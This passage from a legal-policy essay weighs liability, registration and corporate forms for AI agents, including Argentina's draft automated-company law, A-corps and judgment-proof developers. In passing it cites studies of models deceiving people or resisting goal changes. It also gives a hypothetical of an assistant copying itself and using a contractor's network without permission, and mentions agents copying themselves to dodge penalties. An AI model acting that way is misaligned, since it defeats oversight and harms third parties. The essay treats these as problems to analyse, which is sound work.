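which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If the two sides traded every day, each could value the future about 20% less per year and still prefer trade. If they traded once a month, the limit would be about 0.7% per year. An AI system with an urgent goal might therefore attack however many deals were on offer. Trade that became more valuable over time would make peace more attractive, but mutual attack would remain a possible outcome, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If each side expects the other to attack, each still does better by attacking.

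They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but it concerns humans, who cannot copy themselves or have their goals rewritten overnight.

Some philosophers want rights for AI systems for the systems' own sake. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, for example, have argued that some AI systems may deserve moral consideration by 2030. If an AI system can suffer, a right not to be deleted might protect it much as anti-cruelty laws protect animals. This aim is separate from compensating the people an AI system harms, and the two can conflict because a system that courts may not switch off is harder to control. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes to reconcile AI rights with safety by balancing competing rights and requiring due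 process. Salib and Goldstein would base rights on behaviour rather than consciousness, which nobody knows how to detect in an AI system.

### Would an AI system fear a fine?

A fine deters an AI system only if the system keeps the same goals over time. The furniture maker's purchasing agent may have no lasting goals of its own, since it pursues whatever its instructions require and the furniture maker can rewrite them at any time. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models deceived people or resisted attempts to change their goals. These experiments show that models can act strategically to protect a goal. But in one of the studies, the goals came from the models' immediate instructions, so they might have lasted no longer than the task.

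For fines to deter the system, it must also need its money. An agent that wants to buy computing power for years would have good reason to avoid fines, but one with a single narrow task might not care if its account were empty once the task was done. Even a system that cares about money can lose only what it has, so one with few assets would be judgment-proof, like the companies Shavell described.

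Deterrence and compensation can also conflict. Salib and Goldstein would base some penalties on how much an offence helped the AI system gain power, because the offence might not have harmed anyone yet. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. But if the system had also injured someone and the government collected its fine first, there would be less money left to compensate the victim.

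The penalty must also reach the system that broke the law. Humans cannot easily escape their debts by changing identity, because their bodies and social ties are hard to change. Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that an AI agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials. They compare this to setting up a "phoenix company" to continue a business without the debts of the earlier company. Denying agents a right to copy themselves would not solve the problem if the furniture maker could still copy them. One proposed solution is an algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AI agents would run. A penalty would then fall on the company, whichever copy was in charge.

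Salib and Goldstein's proposal does not require lawmakers to release developers from liability. But it would weaken developers' control over AI systems, because the systems could sue anyone who deliberately destroyed them. A developer that could no longer freely delete a system could reasonably argue that it should not be liable for everything the system did. Lawmakers could respond by keeping the developer liable for harm caused by how it trained, tested and released the system.

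Some proposals for AI property rights would leave victims worse off. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems own their computing resources and their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and that this ownership be inalienable, like a human's right to bodily integrity. A court presumably could not seize such property to pay a victim, just as a creditor of the Whanganui River cannot force the sale of riverbed that came from the Crown. Inalienable ownership would also remove much of what an AI system might fear losing.

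### Registering agents that have no owner

Leibo and colleagues have the more practical aim of ensuring that there is always someone or something to hold accountable. Like Kurki, they regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities, but they put more emphasis on how freely societies can rearrange it. An AI agent could be subject to penalties without being able to vote, and could make contracts without anyone deciding whether it was conscious.

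They first consider requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. They think this would not be enough, partly because a known owner might escape liability by arguing that the agent's actions were unforeseeable. Strict liability would largely solve that problem. Their stronger reason is that an owner may hide behind anonymous companies, or may die while the agent keeps running and paying its own server costs.

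One proposal would require agents to register before they can do business. The registrar might check who operates the agent, examine its code and require a deposit that the agent would forfeit if it broke the rules. A court could cancel the registration, and providers of AI models would then refuse to serve the agent. To prevent the use of copies to escape penalties, the registrar could refuse new agents from an operator it had already penalised, or accept them only on probation. In another version, an agent could operate only as part of an organisation, and its supervisors and colleagues would share some of the penalty if it caused harm.

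Cancelling an agent's registration may protect future victims, but only the deposit compensates people the agent has already harmed. Leibo and colleagues also consider treating a penalised agent like a medieval outlaw, so that others could seize its assets without being liable. This would punish the agent, but a stranger might take the assets before the person it had harmed could claim them.

One proposal for agents with a known owner is a "digital peculium". In Roman law, a *peculium* was a fund that an owner let a slave use for business, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. The modern version would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance. If lawmakers also copied the Roman limit on liability, a person with a claim against the agent would lose whatever the fund did not cover, even if the owner could afford to pay. Without the limit, the fund would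 be extra security for the claimant.

The proposal also assumes that the companies providing the underlying models are already accountable. Leibo and colleagues think this will be relatively easy to ensure because such companies are few and easy to identify. But a developer that can be identified is not necessarily liable for harm it could not have foreseen.

### Humans whom the law can question

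Shruti Rajagopalan rejects AI personhood as a solution. In the abstract of a 2026 article, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons have worked for two thousand years because humans held office on their behalf, and the law could find, question, prosecute and replace those humans. The examples range from Roman corporate bodies and Islamic charitable endowments to modern companies, Hindu idols and rivers. AI agents reverse this arrangement because they can act for themselves but have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for them.

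Non-human legal persons have had human representatives before. The Privy Council could call for an independent person to speak for the Mullick family's idol, and the people who nominate the Whanganui River's guardians can remove them. But a representative who must answer questions does not necessarily have to pay the legal person's debts, and the river's guardians generally do not. A rule requiring every AI agent to have a human representative would therefore need a further rule about whose money pays the agent's debts.

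Rajagopalan distinguishes between agents that one company both builds and deploys, agents whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and agents for which nobody can identify either. Rajagopalan applies agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability to each type. All five fail for the third type because there is nobody to hold responsible. Personhood alone would let the victim name the agent as a defendant, but it would not provide a representative to answer the lawsuit, assets to pay the claim or a way to stop the agent.

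Leibo and colleagues could reply that their registered agents would have a deposit and could lose their registration. That is a fair answer for agents that register, but someone who hides behind anonymous companies to avoid liability is unlikely to register an agent and pay a deposit for it.

Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and road haulage companies. The system would have six parts: registration, identification, verification, proof of financial responsibility, records covering the agent's whole life, and a power to suspend it. The aim is to always have a human to hold responsible. Requiring proof of financial responsibility would help victims most directly, and it does not depend on the agent being a legal person.

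*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a similar system but, unlike Leibo and colleagues, would refuse to register agents without owners. An agent that later lost its owner would lose its authority when its credentials expired or when it went too long without checking in, and every participating system would then reject it. This should protect businesses that check credentials, although ownerless agents could still deal with those that do not. If the law one day recognised ownerless agents as persons, the same system could attach duties to them.

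Other scholars also seek the benefits of personhood without the status. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that rules attributing an AI system's acts to humans can achieve the practical results that supporters want from personhood. Baeyaert would allow limited legal recognition for particular uses, provided humans remained ultimately liable. Both approaches work well when a victim can find a responsible human who can pay.

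An agent with no known owner but £50,000 in a bank account is the hardest case for Rajagopalan's approach. Suspending the agent would not compensate anyone it had already harmed, and there might be no human to sue. But lawmakers could, without creating a new legal person, let a court freeze the account, give any owner a chance to come forward, and then use the money to pay the victims, as with an arrested ship.

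## Companies run by AI agents

An AI agent can act through a company, which is already a legal person, without being one itself. Companies can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, so anyone who lets an AI agent make a company's decisions gives the agent much of what legal personhood would. People harmed by an AI-run company could sue the company, but how much they could collect would depend on what it owned and who else was liable.

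### A company with no members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that software could run a US company that had no human owners at all. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Bayern therefore turned to the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, the members, can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. The route has four steps:

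1. A person registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The member gives the company some money or other property.
4. The member resigns, and under the agreement the company carries on without members.

Suppose a programmer does this with a timber-trading program and $20,000. The company owns the money and owes the debts, so no court has to decide whether a program can do either. If the company does not pay for a load of boards, the sawmill can sue it and collect from whatever it has left.

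Bayern's critics, including Scherer, doubt that the statutes allow the last step. Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern answers that an operating agreement can override this rule because it is not on the act's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. But an operating agreement is normally an agreement among members, so it would be strange for one to bind a company that has none. No American court seems to have decided the point. A judge who thought Ana had resigned only so that nobody would be responsible would probably look for a reason to reject the arrangement.

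Bayern also suggested getting around the problem by having two LLCs own each other and follow the same program. More simply, Ana could remain a member and never interfere. Whether she stays or leaves would make little difference to the sawmill in most cases, because limited liability protects her either way. If she stays, though, a court could pierce the corporate veil and make her pay. If she has left, the sawmill would probably have to show that she did something wrong herself, such as releasing a program she knew to be faulty.

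The German behavioural biologist Karsten Brensing has planned a pilot with limited companies in the EU. National law would restrict such a pilot. The managing director of a GmbH, Germany's standard limited company, must be a human, and the company must have share capital of at least €25,000. Software could make a GmbH's decisions in practice, but a human would still have a director's legal duties.

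### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki, who proposed making whoever controls a company liable for its wrongs, agreed with Bayern that software could control a company and found the prospect alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that companies without human controllers would prosper first in crime and terrorism. Ordinary businesses gain little from having no human in charge, but criminal ones gain a great deal because the police cannot imprison a program. The company form would also help conceal the program, since people who deal with a company seldom check who controls it.

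LoPucki thought that governments would struggle to stop AI agents from running companies. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move cheaply to a more permissive place. States and countries also compete for registrations.

The worry about hidden control remains serious because in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a rule that would have made them report the people who ultimately own or control them. The prediction about crime is less certain, because a fraudster can use an AI agent without registering a company, and a company that wants a bank account usually has to identify some humans to the bank.

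### Ooki DAO and the risk of not registering

People can also run a business through software without registering a company. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, people who hold its digital tokens typically vote on decisions, and programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, carry them out. These programs usually follow fixed rules and need not involve AI, but a victim faces the same question of whom they can sue.

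The leading American case is *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*. A company called bZeroX ran software for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money, and in 2021 it handed control to a DAO that later took the name Ooki. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the founders hoped this would put the business beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022 the company and its founders agreed to pay $250,000 for offering illegal trading, and the CFTC sued the DAO for continuing it.

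The DAO had no office or directors, so the judge let the CFTC deliver the lawsuit through a help box on its website and a post in its online forum. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the judge held that it was an unincorporated association and a "person" under the federal commodities statute. He ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

That money was a penalty owed to the government. A related case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, was brought by users who lost money when a thief tricked one of the software's developers and stole about $55 million in cryptocurrency. In March 2023, another federal judge in California let them pursue negligence claims against investors who held the DAO's tokens. The judge found that the users had plausibly alleged that the DAO was a general partnership, in which every partner is liable for all of its debts.

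Neither decision is a strong precedent, since one defendant never appeared and the other case was at an early stage. Treating token holders as partners may be unfair to someone who owned a few tokens and voted once. CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from the agency's action partly because it based liability on voting. Still, the cases suggest that people who leave a software-run business unregistered risk more of their own money than a company's shareholders do. They therefore have good reason to want a registered form with limited liability, which Argentina's government has proposed to give them.

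### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's companies law (see the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*). The bill, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), covers ordinary companies that use AI in place of staff and creates a special form for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs).

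Article 14 applies to any type of company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human workers for its ordinary operation. Such a company must declare this in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It must pay from its own assets for harm its AI agents cause.

Under Argentina's draft law, AI agents could run an automated company's daily business but could not own it or be its administrators, because they would not become persons. Article 1 requires a company to have at least one person as a member, though that person can be another company. Administrators, who have much the same role as directors, must also be persons. If a company serves as administrator, Article 92 requires it to appoint a human to do the job. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) instead describes AI agents owning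 a company that has no shareholders, which the draft would not allow.

Suppose an automated company with assets worth $30,000 operates the forklift that injures the jogger, whose losses come to $100,000. Article 14 helps the jogger because it makes the company liable for its AI agents' harm and does not mention carelessness, although a court might still read ordinary fault rules into it. The jogger could collect $30,000. The draft does not make it easy to recover the other $70,000:

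- *The members* lose only what they agreed to contribute. Article 18 applies this limit even to unpaid wages and taxes.
- *The administrators* pay only if they were careless or acted deliberately. Article 101 rules out strict liability for them and states that they do not guarantee the company's debts.
- *Members or controllers* could have to pay if a court disregarded the company's separate personality under Article 3.

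Article 3 may be the jogger's best chance. It lets a court disregard a company used to frustrate other people's rights, without proof that anyone intended fraud or harm. It also reaches people who control a company without owning it, which could include a developer. But judges must use this power restrictively. The jogger would have to persuade a judge that running a dangerous business with so little money frustrated victims' rights, even though Article 14 sets no minimum capital for automated companies and does not require insurance.

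### Argentina's decentralised form

Articles 258 to 265 would let a DAO register as a company. Its protocol (its technical and governance rules) could make some or all of its decisions. The DAO would need at least one human legal representative to act for it wherever the law requires a human. If anti-money-laundering rules required it to register with Argentina's financial intelligence agency, one representative would also have to serve as its compliance officer.

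The draft deals with some of the practical difficulties in the Ooki case. A DAO would have a registered address and a named representative, so a claimant would know where to serve a lawsuit. It would also have to link every token to an identified owner or risk losing its registration. But identifying the owners would not normally let a victim collect from them, because they would apparently have limited liability.

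The representative would be liable for deliberate harm, abuse of power, or breaking the law, the bylaws or instructions. This seems narrower than an administrator's liability, which covers carelessness. A representative who obeyed the rules might owe nothing for a terrible decision made by the protocol.

The Next Web also mentions a human "promoter" who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The promoter sets up the DAO and signs its founding document. Article 262 imposes unlimited liability only for debts taken on to create and register the DAO, such as a lawyer's unpaid bill. Once the DAO is registered, it takes over those debts and the promoter is free of them. The promoter's liability would not cover an accident a year later, so the jogger could not rely on it.

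Time limits could also hurt victims. The draft bars claims two years after a company is wound up and struck off the register, a shorter period than American states commonly allow. A DAO would have to dissolve if its members permanently lost access to the protocol through no fault of their own. Someone who fell ill several years later because of the DAO's product might have nobody left to sue.

### Milei, Harari and the East India Company

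President Milei has defended the plan by citing the benefits of limited liability, and compared it to the Dutch East India Company, which raised money by selling shares to the public in the early 1600s. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that the same company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Harari argued that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates a liability gap. The Next Web reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

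Harari's example is a better argument against unchecked company power than against companies without humans. The Dutch East India Company had human directors whose identities were known, but the people of Jayakarta had no court that would make those directors pay. Naming a human is therefore not enough to protect victims, who also need a legal claim that leads to compensation.

The comparison does not fully support Milei either. Limited liability encourages people to invest in businesses they do not run, but it does not normally excuse someone who personally causes harm. If a founder configures an AI agent carelessly and then leaves it alone, treating that founder as a passive investor would extend the protection well beyond its usual purpose.

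Milei also argued that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named entity to deal with. That seems right for businesses that register, but the legal category alone would not ensure that they had enough money to pay for an accident.

### The senators' doubts

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June 2026. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) quotes him as seeing no reason to think that non-human companies would be less safe. This may be true of their day-to-day decisions, since a good AI agent could make fewer mistakes than a tired manager, but such a company could still be unable to pay for the accidents it does cause.

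The hearing also raised concerns about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). It ended without a committee report. The debate resumed in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026).

On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, the leader of the governing party's senators, announced that the government was backing down on automated companies with no human participation. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that automated companies would need a responsible human or legal person. Bullrich wanted their managers to include at least one legal person with the skill to control automated systems, so that someone could be held responsible. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also described the change as ruling out companies with no human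 participation.

The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the draft already required an ordinary automated company to have administrators who were persons, although Article 14 did not mention them. The new rule would matter more for a DAO, whose protocol could otherwise make every decision. In either case, the "responsible" legal person could be a shell company with no money. The jogger would benefit only if the final wording made the responsible person pay for accidents that were nobody's fault and required that person to have money or insurance.

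Bullrich's announcement did not satisfy every critic. On 27 September, experts interviewed by the news agency EFE accused the government of trying to turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026). A separate proposal in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also recognise automated companies and DAOs but is intended to keep humans responsible and protect third parties. As of early December 2026, the Senate had apparently not voted on the government's bill, and it was not law.

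### Which AI did it?

Argentina's draft makes a company pay for harm caused by its AI agents, which assumes that a court can tell whose agents caused it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that this will often be difficult. Goldstein and Salib also proposed giving AI systems property and contract rights.

In one hypothetical case, a person lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. It also works with a smart speaker and an online network-mapping service. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The logs show that one AI agent approved the connection, but no company or user admits to running it, and the open-source agents no longer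 exist.

Even counting the AI agents involved is hard. The assistant and its copies might count as one agent because they started out identical, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory. Agents built on different models might count as one if they pursued the same goal. Counting machines would not help, because a single conversation with a model can move between chips in different places.

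Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI systems. "Thin" identity connects each act of an AI system to the human or company behind it, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another according to their lasting goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

Victims mainly need thin identity, because it gives them someone to sue. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law also needs thick identity, because a careful owner often cannot predict or monitor everything an agent does. They compare this to a shop employee who commits murder. It may make sense to hold the employer liable, but the law would not deter murder well if it could never punish the employee.

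The comparison is weaker for compensation. A murderer in prison cannot easily start again under another name, whereas an operator can replace an AI agent in minutes. The law could also hold the owner strictly liable, giving the owner a reason to use safer agents or fewer of them even if no single mistake was predictable. Penalties for the agent would help most when the agent had information about a danger that its owner lacked.

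### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans would own and AI agents would run. The agents themselves would not become legal persons.

Each A-corp would have a unique digital certificate. Its human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other agents. If the furniture maker set up an A-corp to buy timber, the manager might let one agent compare prices and another spend up to £5,000. The sawmill would check the certificate before accepting an order, so it would know which company was buying, no matter how many copies of the agent had worked on the purchase.

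The law would require every A-corp to have identifiable human owners, which is meant to solve the thin identity problem. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

Thick identity is supposed to develop from the A-corp's control of resources. AI agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. An agent with broad permissions and different goals from its manager's might waste or steal these resources, so managers would have reason to choose their agents carefully, audit them and limit their spending. A-corps that did this badly would run out of money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent goals. They expect these A-corps to avoid causing harm because paying damages would reduce their resources.

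The agents could not escape a fine by copying themselves, because a new copy would not inherit the A-corp's money. The managers might still move the money to another A-corp before a court could collect it, for example by paying an inflated price for the other A-corp's services. Courts can often reverse such transfers, but they would first have to find them.

The certificate also suits contracts better than accidents. The sawmill can refuse an order that has no certificate, but the jogger cannot check the forklift's certificate before the boards fall, and a poorly protected router does not check for one. Arbel and colleagues write that, without the certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing. If lawmakers applied that rule to accidents, an A-corp could avoid liability whenever its agents caused harm without using the certificate. To prevent this, lawmakers would need a separate rule making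 the A-corp liable for every agent it ran.

Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough businesses to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they propose legal mandates, enforced partly by controlling access to US markets and compute. This is also their answer to LoPucki's worry that AI-run companies would move to the most permissive country. Controlling access to compute could be effective against companies that need large data centres, but small open-source models can run on ordinary computers.

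### An A-corp with very little money

An A-corp with few assets would have too little reason to be careful, like the judgment-proof companies that Shavell described. Suppose an A-corp has £20,000 and runs a forklift with a 2% chance each year of causing £100,000 of injuries. A £500 safety check that halved the risk would save the A-corp only £200 a year on average, because it could lose no more than its £20,000. If it cared only about its current assets, it would skip the check.

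An AI manager might also care about the company's future. If bankruptcy would also end a business that the manager values at £60,000, the check would be worth £800 a year to it, and it would pay the £500. So Arbel and colleagues may be right that an A-corp could be more careful than its bank balance suggests. But if the accident happened anyway, the jogger could still collect only £20,000, because the company could not pay damages out of the value its manager places on future business.

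Competition would not reliably remove careless A-corps. With a 2% annual risk of an accident, an A-corp that skipped the check would have about an 82% chance of going ten years without one. During that time it would save £500 a year and could charge less than careful competitors.

The human owner might not make up the difference. An owner who had taken reasonable care could owe nothing, and a careless owner might have no savings and have accepted £100 to sign the form. Wealthier owners could spread their forklifts across many small A-corps, as Carlton did with his taxis, and AI managers could handle the extra paperwork at almost no cost.

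Creditors might also have trouble recovering money from an A-corp's compute. If the A-corp owned its chips, a court could sell them. But if it had prepaid for time in a data centre, the contract might forbid a transfer, and the agents might use up the time before the case ended. A registry could reduce these problems by refusing certificates to A-corps without adequate insurance and suspending certificates when policies lapsed.

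## How AI personhood could shield a developer

There are four ways an AI agent's legal personhood could help its developer escape liability for harm. The developer could argue that the law makes the agent liable in its place. It could leave victims with a judgment against an agent that has no money. It could claim that the agent's decision broke the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the harm. Or it could benefit if jurors and prosecutors blame the agent instead. All four depend on legal rules beyond personhood itself, so a statute could make AI agents legal persons and still block these routes.

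Suppose a developer uses its own AI agent to run a chemical plant. A bad decision by the agent could release toxic gas and cause $100 million in injuries to people living nearby, who have no contract with the developer.

### Replacing the developer as the defendant

The agent fully replaces the developer as the liable party only if a statute makes the agent's liability exclusive, so that the people harmed can sue only the agent. International treaties on nuclear power do something similar. They make a plant's operator liable for accidents and generally release the reactor's supplier, but they also require the operator to carry insurance or other financial security.

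Mukherjee and Chang describe a comparable proposal in which an AI system would be a legal person with limited liability and compulsory insurance, and its human creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. Skipping a sensible safety test might count as ordinary carelessness rather than egregious conduct. In that case, the developer of the plant's agent would owe the residents nothing, and they could collect only what the insurance policy covered.

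Without such a statute, the usual rule is that making one party liable does not release another. If a lorry driver runs someone over because the employer neglected the brakes, the employer is liable for its own negligence whether or not the driver was also careless. A personhood statute that did not mention developers would therefore still let the residents sue the developer for careless design or testing.

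Even if a personhood statute does not release anyone from liability, victims could lose money in American states where each defendant owes only its own share of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked mock jurors to divide the fault for several accidents involving AI. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three of them put 10% on the victim, 40% on the company that deployed the AI system, 35% on its user and 15% on the system itself. Real jurors cannot assign fault to an AI system today because it is not a legal person. If it were one and had no money, a victim with a $100,000 loss might be unable to collect the system's $15,000 share. Some states reduce this problem by dividing an insolvent party's share among the other parties.

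Vicarious liability would solve this problem. Under the American Law Institute's summary of the law, an employer owes the employee's share of the damages as well as its own. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If a statute treated the deployer of an AI system like an employer, the deployer in the manuscript case would owe 55% of the damages. Personhood could then leave the victim better off than if jurors had to ignore the system's part in the leak.

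In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) expects AI personhood to make developers harder to sue under product liability law. It would also be unclear which entity was responsible, because a chatbot is an interface to a model that runs across many data centres. The residents might sue the agent at the plant and then face an argument that they should have sued the underlying model.

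A company can also claim a person's rights for its AI system without claiming that the system is a person. In the *Garcia* case over a teenager's suicide, Character Technologies argued that the US Constitution "protects speech, not just human speakers", and so protected its chatbots' output. As Ehrett recounts, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold that the output was speech. If a higher court disagreed with her, this defence might protect chatbot developers more than personhood would, but it would be much less useful to a company whose agent had caused harm through a physical action, such as opening a valve.

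### An agent that cannot pay

A developer can also avoid most of the cost if the residents win against the agent but can collect only from the agent's own assets. This can happen only if the law limits the developer's liability for the agent's debts and does not effectively require the agent to hold enough money or insurance. The developer loses this protection if it must pay whatever the agent cannot.

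Shavell's argument about judgment-proof companies can be written as a formula. In the version that Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, uses, a party chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. An accident does harm *h*, and the party has assets *y*. The best level of care for society as a whole minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

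*x + p(x) × h*

But a party that must pay for the harm cannot lose more than it has, so it minimises

*x + p(x) × min(y, h)*

where *min(y, h)* is the smaller of its assets and the harm. The two formulas are the same if the party can pay in full. If it cannot, Shavell proves that it takes too little care, and that the fewer assets it has, the less care it takes.

At the chemical plant, *h* is $100 million. Suppose a $1 million test would cut the probability of an accident from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose also that the residents can collect only from a $5 million fund, which the developer gave the agent and would lose in an accident.

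| | Without the test | With the test | Saved by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $2,000,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Expected payments from the fund | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |

The test is worth running, because it prevents $1.5 million of expected harm for $1 million. But it saves the developer only $75,000, so a developer that cared only about its own costs would skip it. Because the test lowers the probability of an accident by 1.5 percentage points, it pays for itself only if

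*0.015 × y > $1 million*

or when the assets that the residents can reach exceed about $67 million. A developer worth $10 billion would run the test if it were liable for the full harm. If its liability stopped at the agent's $5 million, the same developer would not.

The limit also affects whether the developer uses the agent. Without the test, running the plant with the agent costs society $2 million in expected harm but costs the developer only $100,000. The developer would therefore use an agent that earned it $300,000, even though the agent would do far more harm than good.

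As Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the problem is smaller if the law makes the party pay only for carelessness. Under strict liability, the test reduces the chance of a payment, but under a negligence rule, a developer that runs the test owes nothing even if an accident happens. The test would then pay for itself once reachable assets exceeded $50 million instead of $67 million. This assumes that a court could tell which tests a careful developer would have run, which may be difficult when the agent is of a new kind.

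The developer would also have little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, because 95% of the premium would cover losses that it would not otherwise bear.

As with the A-corp's forklift, the prospect of losing future business could change the calculation. If the developer would lose more than about $62 million in future business after an accident, on top of the $5 million fund, the developer would run the test anyway. A famous AI company might well lose that much, but a small one that could start again under another name might lose almost nothing. Shavell also notes that customers who understand a risk will pay less for a dangerous product, which gives its maker a reason to improve it. The plant's neighbours are not its customers, so they cannot apply this pressure.

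### Tin traders and subsidiaries

In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant predicted that people would exploit electronic personhood to avoid the consequences of their own conduct. Their main example was the International Tin Council, an organisation through which states tried to control the world tin market. The Council ran up large debts and could not pay them when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors tried to collect from the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords rejected their claims, because the contracts were with the Council and no rule of English or international law made its members liable for its debts.

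Bryson and her co-authors argue that an AI person could leave its victims in the same position. They also point to the opposite problem with the United Nations, which has money but which people cannot reliably sue. They doubt that veil piercing would solve the problem, since courts use it cautiously and it works only if there is someone behind the AI system. Thompson's study of American cases suggests that veil piercing is less rare than its critics sometimes imply. But those cases involved a familiar kind of company, whereas judges had little precedent for the Tin Council.

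The Tin Council case shows the risk of creating a legal person by statute without specifying who pays its debts, but it is less useful as a guide to accidents. The Council's creditors had chosen to lend to it or trade with it, and they were suing the states over the Council's contracts. The residents near the chemical plant never chose to deal with the agent, and they could claim that the developer itself was careless. If a statute doesn't specify who is liable, the creators of a new legal person may avoid its debts, but they are still normally liable for their own wrongs.

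In the Future of Life Institute's objection, Brakel likens an AI person to a subsidiary that a company sets up abroad. The company could have the AI entity take risks that the company would not take itself, and "simply let it fail when things go wrong". Brakel adds that people might attribute war crimes to AI weapons.

Developers can already put risky agents into ordinary subsidiaries, but subsidiaries come with safeguards that an AI person would lack unless a statute supplied them. A subsidiary usually has directors with legal duties and must file some information with a public register, and a court can apply established rules on veil piercing. A developer could also run thousands of copies of an agent, each with a small fund, much as William Carlton divided his taxis among separate companies, but at lower cost.

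However, a subsidiary protects its parent from the subsidiary's debts, not from liability for what the parent itself does. Even after *Bestfoods*, a parent company that itself operates a polluting plant has to pay for the clean-up. A developer that trains, updates and runs its agent is more like that parent than like a passive shareholder. Brakel's comparison is therefore right about debts that belong only to the agent, but it does not show that a developer could escape liability for careless training.

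Under existing law, a careful developer may owe nothing, so Brakel overstates developers' liability in writing that the companies that create AI systems are "on the hook" under the status quo.

### When personhood adds a defendant

Alexander and Caviola (2026) defend the possibility of AI personhood by pointing to cases where nobody was careless and the victim would otherwise have nobody to sue. They accept that lawmakers might write a personhood law that shields developers, and they want any law granting personhood to preserve companies' incentives to take responsibility.

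Whether personhood would help the people near the chemical plant depends on what they could collect without it. The table assumes that the developer can pay $100 million, the agent has $5 million, and a new statute makes the agent liable without proof of carelessness.

| Situation | Residents collect without AI personhood | Residents collect with it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer was careless, and the statute keeps it liable | $100 million | $100 million |
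| Nobody was careless, and only negligence law applies to the developer | Nothing | $5 million |
| The developer would have been strictly liable, but the statute makes the agent solely liable | $100 million | $5 million |

Supporters of personhood usually have in mind the case in which the developer was not careless. They are right that the residents would gain in that case, and that the developer would not escape any liability it now has. Critics are right about statutes under which personhood replaces strict liability or releases a careless developer.

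Personhood could also discourage lawmakers from making developers strictly liable, because an agent with a $5 million fund might look like a reasonable compromise. If they accepted it, the residents would be $5 million better off than under the old law but $95 million worse off than under strict liability.

### Breaking the chain of causation

A developer might instead admit that it was careless but deny that its carelessness caused the harm. Courts sometimes accept this argument when another person's free and deliberate act comes between the carelessness and the harm. If a shopkeeper forgets to lock the door and a thief steals an axe and attacks someone with it, the shopkeeper will probably not be liable for the attack. Today, an AI agent's decision to open a valve looks more like a malfunction than the thief's choice, because the agent is not another person. If the agent were a legal person,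 the developer could argue that it had chosen to open the valve.

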